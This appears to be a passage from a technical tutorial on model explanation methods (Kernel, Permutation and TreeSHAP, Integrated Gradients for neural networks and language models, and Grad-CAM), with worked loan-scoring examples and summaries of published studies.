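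Interventional values are better for explaining why a lender's software produced a particular score, because they assign zero to any field the software never used. The analyst should still check how many of the filled-in records are implausible. Papers also use the labels inconsistently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which still calls the choice controversial, lists some papers as interventional that Chen and colleagues list as observational. A report should therefore state how the analyst filled in absent features instead of relying on the label.

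### Kernel SHAP, Permutation SHAP and TreeSHAP

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME, but its weights depend only on k, the number of the M features that keep the applicant's values:

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are switched off, but SHAP's are high both when few features are kept and when nearly all are. With 12 features, a combination that keeps one gets 252 times the weight of a combination that keeps six. When k is 0 or M, the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the base value and the applicant's score exactly.

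In the loan example, with no high debt and no late payment as the reference, the constant must be 10 and the two coefficients must add up to 50. The score is 30 with only the debt and 20 with only the late payment, which would suggest coefficients of 20 and 10. Those add up to only 30, which is 20 short. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, giving coefficients of 30 for the debt and 20 for the late payment.

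Kernel SHAP is exact for a given background dataset if it scores all 2^M combinations of the M features. When there are too many combinations to score, it has to sample them. For each combination, it fills in the missing features with values from every background record, so ten features and 100 records require 102,400 scores per applicant. At that setting, Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain the scores of 9,000 borrowers on one NVIDIA L40S processor.

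Permutation SHAP samples orderings of the features and averages each feature's changes across them. The standard software goes through each ordering forwards and then backwards, so every pair of features appears in both orders. If the model contains only interactions between pairs, as the toy formula does, going through one ordering both ways gives the exact answer. Otherwise, the estimate improves with more orderings.

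In both methods, the values add up correctly even when the sample is much too small, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which uses the tree structure instead of sampling combinations of features. Additivity lets it explain each tree separately and add the results. A brute-force calculation takes time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M, for M features and T trees with up to L leaves each. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth. With 12 features and trees of depth six, M × 2^M is 49,152 and D² is 36. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reach low-noise values on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features.

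TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different values for the same prediction. One takes background data and computes interventional values. The other needs only the model file. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. The result has been described as a conditional expectation, but with correlated features it also depends on the order of the splits.

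Suppose 40 per cent of applicants have both problems, 40 per cent have neither, and 10 per cent have each problem alone. The base value is then 33, leaving 27 points to divide. The toy formula can be written as a tree that tests debt first or as one that tests late payments first. Each applicant gets the same score from either tree.

| Method | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 16 | 11 |
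| Conditional, from the true proportions | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| TreeSHAP from the model file, tree tests debt first | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| TreeSHAP from the model file, tree tests late payments first | 10 | 17 |

The main reason for the same refusal differs between the last two rows, even though the model is in effect the same. When absent features are filled in from background data, the order of the splits makes no difference, which is a good reason to use background data in a dispute.

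| Method | Work per explanation | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Combinations × background records | When it scores all 2^M combinations |
| Permutation SHAP | About 2M × background records for each round trip | When features interact only in pairs, or after all orderings |
| TreeSHAP with background data | Proportional to trees × leaves × background records | Always, for that background |
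| TreeSHAP from the model file | Proportional to trees × leaves × depth² | Always, for its own way of filling in absent features |

"Exact" here means free of sampling error. It does not mean that the background or the way of filling in features suits the question.

### Can an important feature get zero?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP even when its values are calculated exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can be necessary to a prediction and get a value of zero, while a feature that makes no difference to the prediction gets a positive value.

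Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. If all four possible inputs are equally common, SHAP attributes 0 to A and 0.25 to B for the input in which both are 1, even though changing that output requires changing A.

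The zero comes from two effects that cancel. If we learn first that A is 1, the expected output rises from the average of 0.75 to 1, an increase of 0.25. If we learn first that B is 1, the expected output rises to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a decrease of 0.25. The features in this example are independent, so the interventional and conditional approaches give the same result.

Huang and Marques-Silva test SHAP against a logical definition of relevance: a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output when held fixed. In the loan example with a cut-off of 25, high debt alone guarantees refusal, but a late payment alone does not. The late payment is therefore irrelevant to the refusal, although SHAP assigns it 20 of the 50 points when applied to the score.

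*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a score of zero for the one feature that matters will mislead people, even if attribution and relevance measure different things.

The reply is mathematically correct, since SHAP divides the gap between this output and the average output and was not designed to identify what guarantees the output. But the critics are right that people misread the numbers. Someone who sees a zero beside A will conclude that A played no part, which is false in this example. An analyst who wants to say that a feature made no difference needs to run a counterfactual test.

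The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the averaging over orderings but propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids these failures. Létoffé and colleagues describe the new definition as replacing v with a function based on the logical test. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the definitions proposed by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi also have critical limitations.

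Kumar and colleagues also doubt, more generally, whether averaging over combinations of features answers anything people want to know when they ask for an explanation. They advise using Shapley values only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. The toy lender with a stated reference applicant is arguably such a setting, but a model with hundreds of correlated features and an unexamined background is not.

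### From single cases to global plots

The most common chart for summarizing SHAP values across many people has one bar per feature, showing the average absolute value. If the values kept their signs, positive and negative ones would cancel in the average. In a linear model that uses the same population as the background data, every feature's signed average would be exactly zero.

A bar does not show whether a feature matters a little to everyone or a lot to a few. Among 1,000 applicants, a feature that moves every score by 1 point gets a bar of the same length as one that moves only ten people's scores, by 100 points each. Lundberg and colleagues recommend the beeswarm plot, which shows each person as a dot. In their model of death risk, trained on 14,407 people, many medical tests had long tails of dots on the high-risk side, because they had little effect on most people's predicted risk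 but raised it greatly for a few.

Beeswarm plots do not show which features act together. A dependence plot, which plots a feature's value against its SHAP value, shows this only partially. In the same model, people with a blood pressure of 180 had SHAP values for it that varied widely, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more at younger ages. SHAP interaction values separate such effects. For the toy applicant, compared with someone who has neither problem, they would show 20 points for debt alone, 10 for the late payment alone and a further 20 for having both. Ordinary SHAP values divide that further 20 between debt and the late payment.

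Pooling can also show where a model is going wrong. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then divided its prediction error among the features over three later years of data. They had deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through that period. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for one of the rooms showed when it began. Another plot revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed.

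A plot of SHAP explanations covers only the cases included in it, however many there are. Günther and colleagues extended their result about SHAP and unrestricted decision trees from one explanation to any finite number. Sheh makes a related point about the waterfall chart, which shows one person's SHAP values as steps from the base value to the score. The chart does not show what would happen if that person's details changed slightly.

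### Settings to record

| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Model version, and whether the values explain a probability, log-odds or points |
| Software | Package, version and method, including which version of TreeSHAP |
| Features | The full list, and any columns treated as one feature |
| Background data | The records themselves, how the analyst chose them, their number and weights, and any K-means step |
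| Absent features | Interventional, conditional or by training counts in the tree, with the procedure in words |
| Sampling | Number of combinations or orderings, and all random seeds |
| Results | Base value, every SHAP value and the model's score |

The output scale matters because SHAP values for log-odds, which many credit models return, do not convert exactly into SHAP values for a probability. Reporting only "default settings" is as inadequate for SHAP as it is for LIME, because the defaults can change. Lundberg and colleagues describe a version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts by default, but Janzing and colleagues noted later in 2019 that the software had changed.

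The analyst should record the unit of the sampling budget as well as the number, because Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP count evaluations differently. Recording the seed may not be enough either. Hwang and colleagues found that reruns can change the top-ranked features, and they report that the seed for Kernel SHAP's combinations has no effect when the software samples them. The analyst should therefore save the sampled combinations and their scores so that another expert can repeat the regression.

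## Integrated Gradients for neural networks, including language models

When SHAP uses a single reference applicant, it switches features one at a time from the reference's values to the real applicant's. Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, in small steps along a straight line, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature at each step.

### Why a plain gradient can mislead

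The gradient-based explanation that needs the least computation uses only the gradient at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable, equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1), to show how it can fail. The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a small change in x doesn't change the output, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

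Confident classifiers behave in the same way. Once an image network's probability for "dog" is close to 1, small changes to the picture barely affect that probability, and the gradient can be close to zero even for the pixels that show the dog.

For the toy lender, the plain gradient gives too much credit instead of too little. At the refused applicant, it is 40 for debt and 30 for the late payment. These values equal the drops from clearing each problem, so together they count the 20-point interaction twice.

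### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance each feature has moved by its average gradient along the line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, x is the input and x′ is the reference input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the reference to the input. For F(x) = min(x, 1), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the whole output.

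In the loan example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and both features equal α along the way. The gradient for debt is 20 + 20α, which rises from 20 to 40 and averages 30. The gradient for the late payment is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. The credits are therefore 30 and 20, which add up to 50.

SHAP gives the same answer with this reference, but the two methods can differ. Suppose a lender scores a couple by the smaller of their two incomes. The incomes are 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 for both. The first income is smaller all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire score of 1. Shapley values give each income one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

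They designed the method to have three properties:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the input's score minus the reference's score.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets some credit. The plain gradient violates this for min(x, 1).
- Implementation invariance: two models that return the same output for every possible input get the same credits, however their developers built them.

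Adding up gradients along a curved path would also satisfy all three. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values.

DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, older methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, lack implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that have it. However, the version of TreeSHAP that needs only the model file lacks it, because it gave different values for two trees that computed the same toy score.

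"Every possible input" includes inputs that no applicant could have. Suppose a second lender uses 20d²l in place of 20dl. Both lenders give every real applicant the same score, because d is always 0 or 1 and squaring it doesn't change it. But the path passes through values such as half a debt, where the two formulas give different scores. For the second lender, Integrated Gradients attributes 33.3 to debt and 16.7 to the late payment. SHAP evaluates only the four real combinations and attributes 30 and 20 for both lenders, so it is the safer choice for yes-or-no features.

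### Checking the number of steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

| Steps (m) | Debt | Late payment | Total (should be 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 30.5 | 20.5 | 51 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 20.1 | 50.2 |

With one step, the result is the plain gradient. With more steps, the analyst uses completeness to check the result, comparing the total with the difference between the two scores and adding steps if the gap is too large. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of that difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear.

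This check is more informative than the same check on Kernel SHAP, whose values add up correctly even when the sample is too small. The check can still miss errors that cancel out, so doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual credits is also worthwhile. The analyst should record the number of steps and the remaining gap.

### Choosing the reference input

Completeness holds for any reference input, so checking for it cannot reveal a bad reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores close to zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference for explaining a picture of an elephant, the result would include traces of the altered microscope.

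"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the reference for image inputs. The paper applies Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The credit was concentrated on visible lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, and the paper concludes that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. That is plausible, but a different reference might have changed the pattern.

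A pixel that equals the reference gets zero credit, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. On a chest X-ray, air looks black, and a network might recognise a collapsed lung by a dark area. With a black reference, the fully black pixels in that area would get no credit, however much the network relied on them. A white reference causes the same problem for white pixels.

| Reference | What the credits explain | Main weakness |
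|---|---|---|
| Black image | The difference from a picture with no light | Black areas get no credit |
| Blurred copy of the image | The effect of edges and fine detail | Smooth areas hardly change, so they tend to get little credit |
| Average of the data | The difference from an average record | The average may not resemble any real case |
| Many real examples, with the credits averaged | The difference from typical inputs | More computation, and the examples need justifying |

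*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that each choice of baseline assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) warns that a single-colour baseline image usually biases the result, and recommends averaging over several baselines. A common way to create them is to add random noise to the input.

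Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws its references from the training data and averages the results. In the loan example, if half the references have neither problem and half have only a late payment, debt gets 35 and the late payment 10, the same values SHAP gives with that background data. Expected Gradients keeps the properties of Integrated Gradients, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that on images the method often gives too much credit to irrelevant background.

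Other variants replace the straight-line path, on which every pixel brightens at the same rate. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) describes a method that brings in the least important pixels first, which left less noise outside the object in a picture of a flower pot. Another variant starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

### Words, embeddings and the empty text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradients exist for these numbers but not for words, so Integrated Gradients returns a credit for each number, often thousands per token. Adding them up gives one credit per token and preserves completeness. *DBR* (2025), which uses Integrated Gradients to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts, instead takes the norm of the credits, which is the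 square root of the sum of their squares. If a token's credits are 3 and −4, the sum is −1 and the norm is 5. The norm shows that the token had an effect, but not whether it raised or lowered the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues found such a shortcut in a network that predicted what type of answer a question called for. The network treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

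Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses embeddings filled with zeros, which do not correspond to any word, and argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three other baselines: the embedding of a mask token, which marks a hidden word; the embedding of a padding token, which fills unused space; and the average of all embeddings. All three leave the markers for the start and end of the text in place, so those markers get no credit. The paper also describes a version that masks one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

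The mask token is a sensible baseline for models trained to fill in hidden words, but most chatbots are trained to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no trained representation of missing information and never learned to interpret zeros or padding that way.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined why a small Llama model predicted the word "liberal" to describe a person. The plain gradient pointed to "Columbia" in the prompt, whereas Integrated Gradients with a zero reference assigned most of the attribution to the first few tokens. Near the start of the path, where every embedding is almost zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of such models to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of their content.

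They also tested the methods on two datasets and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They blanked out the tokens with the most credit and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell. Integrated Gradients came first in only one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used 20 steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for translation, so numerical error may explain part of the poor result. But the almost-empty texts at the start of the path would be just as unnatural with more steps.

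Real prompts can serve as references instead. *XU-RS* (2026) applied Expected Gradients to two language models answering multiple-choice questions, using 256 training prompts for one and three sets of 1,024 for the other. A real prompt avoids starting from unnatural text, but the points between two prompts are still mixtures of embeddings that no text would produce.

### Long answers and written reasoning

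A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. An analyst who wants to explain a whole response therefore needs a single score for it. The usual choice is its log-probability:

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. The analyst keeps the response fixed and measures how its probability depends on the prompt. This does not show what the model would have written for a different prompt. To find out, the analyst has to change the prompt and generate new responses, preferably several, since a model's output is usually partly random.

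Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that explaining a 5,000-token response with Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours. They also identify a more fundamental problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave Qwen-3 8B a long text and a question whose answer depended on several scattered facts, then traced the answer back with a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. The model's own reasoning received about 80 per cent of the attribution, rising to over 90 per cent as the reasoning got longer. The share of key prompt tokens ranked in the top 10 per cent by attribution fell from 26 per cent when the model answered directly to below 10 per cent when it reasoned first.

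The attribution is correct, since the answer does depend directly on the last lines of reasoning, but an investigator usually wants to know which part of the file led to those lines. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, first traces the answer and then traces the reasoning tokens that received credit. If the first pass assigns 10 per cent of the credit to the prompt and 90 per cent to the reasoning, and the second moves 40 per cent of the reasoning's credit to the prompt, the prompt ends up with 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 per cent. The other 54 per cent stays with the reasoning unless the analyst adds more passes.

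On tasks that required following a variable through a series of assignments, FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76 per cent of the key tokens, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for the best older method. It took under 20 seconds for a 5,000-token response. Pan and colleagues caution that its scores measure how much information a token contributes rather than its causal effect.

DeltaTrace (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Integrated Gradients. It runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy in which end-of-text markers replace the tokens under study, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. The credits can be positive or negative and add up to the whole change, so the analyst can total them by sentence or paragraph.

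Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace divides the change separately at each operation in the network, so the order of operations can affect the result. For a product of three inputs that all go from 0 to 1, it assigns half the credit to whichever input the network multiplies in last and a quarter to each of the others, while Integrated Gradients would assign a third to each.

Liang and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients by hiding facts in long texts and counting how many of the relevant tokens it ranked in the top 10 per cent of all tokens. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered 67 per cent of the relevant tokens when the question asked for two facts, 47 per cent for four and 14 per cent for eight. The fixed 10 per cent limit may partly explain the fall, since it had to cover more facts. Integrated Gradients recovered more than FlashTrace each time, but removing FlashTrace's top-ranked tokens reduced the response's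 probability faster. The tokens a researcher considers evidence are therefore not always the ones that most affect the model's output.

Some of what a model writes doesn't come from the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences an attribution had identified had a limited effect on the output, because models can write plausible text from memory. If a model's refusal letter mentions unstable employment, the phrase may come from letters in its training data rather than the applicant's file. An attribution to the prompt cannot identify which training documents are responsible.

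Token attribution also does not establish that the written reasoning is an accurate account of the computation. It treats the reasoning as text that the model reads while producing the answer. If a sentence about the applicant's debts receives high attribution, the answer depended on that sentence, but factors that appear nowhere in the reasoning may have led the model to write it. Sundararajan and colleagues said that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses, a limitation that matters more when the output is an argument.

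Integrated Gradients is harder to apply to an AI agent that works in several steps. Suppose the agent queries a credit database, summarises the result and then recommends refusing credit. Gradients cannot pass through the database query, so the analyst has to explain each call to the model separately and connect the calls using the saved queries and results. Without those records, the analyst cannot trace the refusal back to an entry in the database.

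An analyst without access to the weights can use occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as hiding or replacing one token or passage at a time and measuring the change in a score such as the response's log-probability. Occlusion needs only queries, provided the company's interface returns probabilities for a response the analyst supplies.

### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP values

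Asking a language model to explain its output takes much less computation than calculating attributions. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, 2025) compared the two approaches using about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 features each. They trained LightGBM, a model made of decision trees, on 80 per cent of the loans. They also gave the details of individual loans to three open language models, which had not been trained on the task, and asked for the probability of full repayment.

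They then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The other columns give the SHAP importance of five features. LendingClub assigns each loan a grade from A to G and divides each grade into five sub-grades.

| Model | AUC | Sub-grade | Grade | Annual income | Interest rate | Debt-to-income ratio |
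|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The language models relied most on the grade, while LightGBM relied most on the sub-grade. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the sub-grade contains the grade. The models differed more clearly on the length of the loan, which had an importance of 0.023 for LightGBM but only 0.002 for Gemma and 0.000 for Qwen.

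AlMarri and colleagues named each feature to the models and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral. They report a detailed comparison of the answers with SHAP values for two features, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. In all three models' answers, a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen agreed, but Gemma's were positive at high ratios, meaning that the ratio raised the predicted chance of repayment. For the sub-grade, the answers and the SHAP values agreed for all three models.

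AlMarri and colleagues conclude that stated reasons often do not match SHAP values, but this comparison contains one mismatch in six. The question also named a feature without describing any applicant, so the answers give a general view of lending, not the reason for a particular score. The models are small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

The SHAP values could also be wrong. To limit computation, AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orderings of the features per loan and reduced the background data to five averaged records, which by their estimate still required about 440 model calls per loan. A counterfactual test would help check the SHAP values by raising the debt-to-income ratio in those loan files, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether Gemma's estimate of repayment goes up or down.

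## Grad-CAM: showing which image regions support a label

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) produces a smooth heatmap from grids of numbers near the end of an image network, which are much smaller than the image itself. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its own score, and the result can look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM is especially common in medical imaging. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, 47 of which used an explanation method. Of those 47, 31 used Grad-CAM, three used SHAP and one used LIME.

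### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional network passes small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so they respond to larger patterns, such as a dog's ear. The grids usually shrink in later layers, but a cell at the top left still corresponds roughly to the top left of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend using the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because its filters respond to parts of objects and its maps still show where those parts are.

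The analyst runs the image through the network and chooses a label. The starting point is the label's score, y, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Software computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer. The average gradient over the cells of map Aₖ is that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Z is the number of cells. The weight is positive if stronger responses in the map would, on average, raise the label's score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

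L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Finally, the software enlarges L to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and displays them as colours over the image.

Suppose a layer has two 2 × 2 maps. The first has a weight of 0.5 and responds only in the top-left cell. The second has a weight of −1 and responds only in the bottom-right cell.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
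|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 × A₁ − 1 × A₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| After ReLU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left remains. The bottom right counted against the label four times as strongly as the top left counted for it, but the heatmap doesn't show this. In many networks, the totals before ReLU add up to the label's score, apart from a constant. Here they add up to −1.5, so the image as a whole counted against the label, even though the heatmap shows the top left at full brightness.

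Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because they wanted to locate objects. Keeping them raised the error rate for drawing a box around the right object from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. An investigator, however, usually needs the evidence both for and against a label. One way to find the evidence against it is to reverse the sign of the gradient and repeat the calculation, which in this example leaves only the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, but the method does not test a counterfactual, since that would require changing the image and rerunning the network. Saving the totals before ReLU gives the same information with no extra computation.

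The heatmap also depends on which label is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" marked the lower part of the hydrant, and the heatmap for "yellow" marked the cap.

Grad-CAM can produce a convincing heatmap for a label the network rejects. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small for people to notice to a photograph of a dog and a cat, so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The heatmaps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a well-placed heatmap is no evidence that the network chose that label. An analyst should therefore report the label's score next to the heatmap.

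### The doctor and nurse experiment

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut that a network had learned. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but was only 82 per cent accurate on the test images.

The heatmaps marked people's faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training data, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90 per cent accurate on a more balanced test set. In their examples, the new heatmaps marked white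 coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The pattern of errors and the count of men and women in the training data showed that gender was the problem. The heatmaps alone did not show this, since a bright face could equally reflect age or glasses. The heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to count, though counting first could have revealed the imbalance without them. The two accuracies are also not directly comparable if the second test set was more balanced than the first.

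### Resolution and choice of layer

Enlarging the grid adds no detail, and some networks have grids coarser than 14 by 14 cells. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the convolutional network DenseNet-121 reduces each X-ray to maps of 10 by 10 cells. If the X-ray is 40 centimetres wide, each cell covers 4 centimetres. Thin objects can disappear, as bicycles did in one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples.

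Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to simpler patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps from earlier layers located objects progressively less well. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar heatmaps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its feature maps.

It is better for an analyst to choose the layer in advance than to try several and present the best-looking heatmap. It is also better to record the layer along with the model version, the label, the score, the values before ReLU and the method used to enlarge the heatmap.

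### Regions the network did not use

Averaging the gradient treats every part of a feature map as equally important, which can be wrong. Suppose a single 2×2 map has a 1 in the top left and bottom right cells. The network's last layer multiplies the top left by 3 and the bottom right by −1, and ignores the other two cells, so the score is 2. The four gradients are 3, −1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM's heatmap therefore gives both corners 0.5, even though the bottom right lowered the score.

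Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed HiResCAM as a remedy. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. In the example, HiResCAM gives 3 to the top left and −1 to the bottom right, which are the terms that make up the score.

Whether the two methods differ depends on the network's final layers. A fully connected layer computes each score as a weighted sum of all its inputs.

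| End of the network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Averages each map, then one fully connected layer (standard ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Matches the terms of the score | Same heatmap |
| One fully connected layer, no averaging | Can mark cells that did not raise the score | Matches the terms of the score |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The guarantees apply to cells in the last convolutional layer, before ReLU, rather than to pixels. Each cell responds to a much larger area of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap, so a bright cell at the edge of a lung may partly reflect a feature some distance away. The doctor and nurse network belongs in the bottom row, which is another reason to rely more on its errors and training data than on its heatmaps.

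Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from a network for which HiResCAM is exact. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmap to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's heatmap more focused 80 per cent of the time and HiResCAM's 13 per cent. The less accurate heatmap was therefore often more convincing. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

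Several other variants exist:

- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a more detailed pixel-level map. Draelos and Carin cite research in which it still produced convincing pictures after researchers had randomised the network's weights.
- Grad-CAM++ weights the cells of a map individually. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports that its heatmaps of brain tumours were more focused than Grad-CAM's.
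- Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and weights the map by the resulting score.

A more focused heatmap is not necessarily more faithful to the network. Keeping the negative values has a clearer benefit. For *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), an expert reviewed heatmaps of 87 prostate tissue slides, made with HiResCAM and with CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. Both methods marked patterns that indicate cancer, and CAM also marked patterns typical of non-cancerous tissue.

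### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a token, and mix information between tokens in attention layers. After several layers, a patch's token can contain information from anywhere in the image, so each cell of the heatmap corresponds less closely to the part of the image beneath it.

Analysts apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer by arranging its patch tokens in a grid and treating them as the cells of feature maps. The formulas stay the same, but the choice of layer matters. Some transformers predict the label from one extra token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. Chapagai and colleagues avoided this problem by using the tokens that enter the last block's attention layer.

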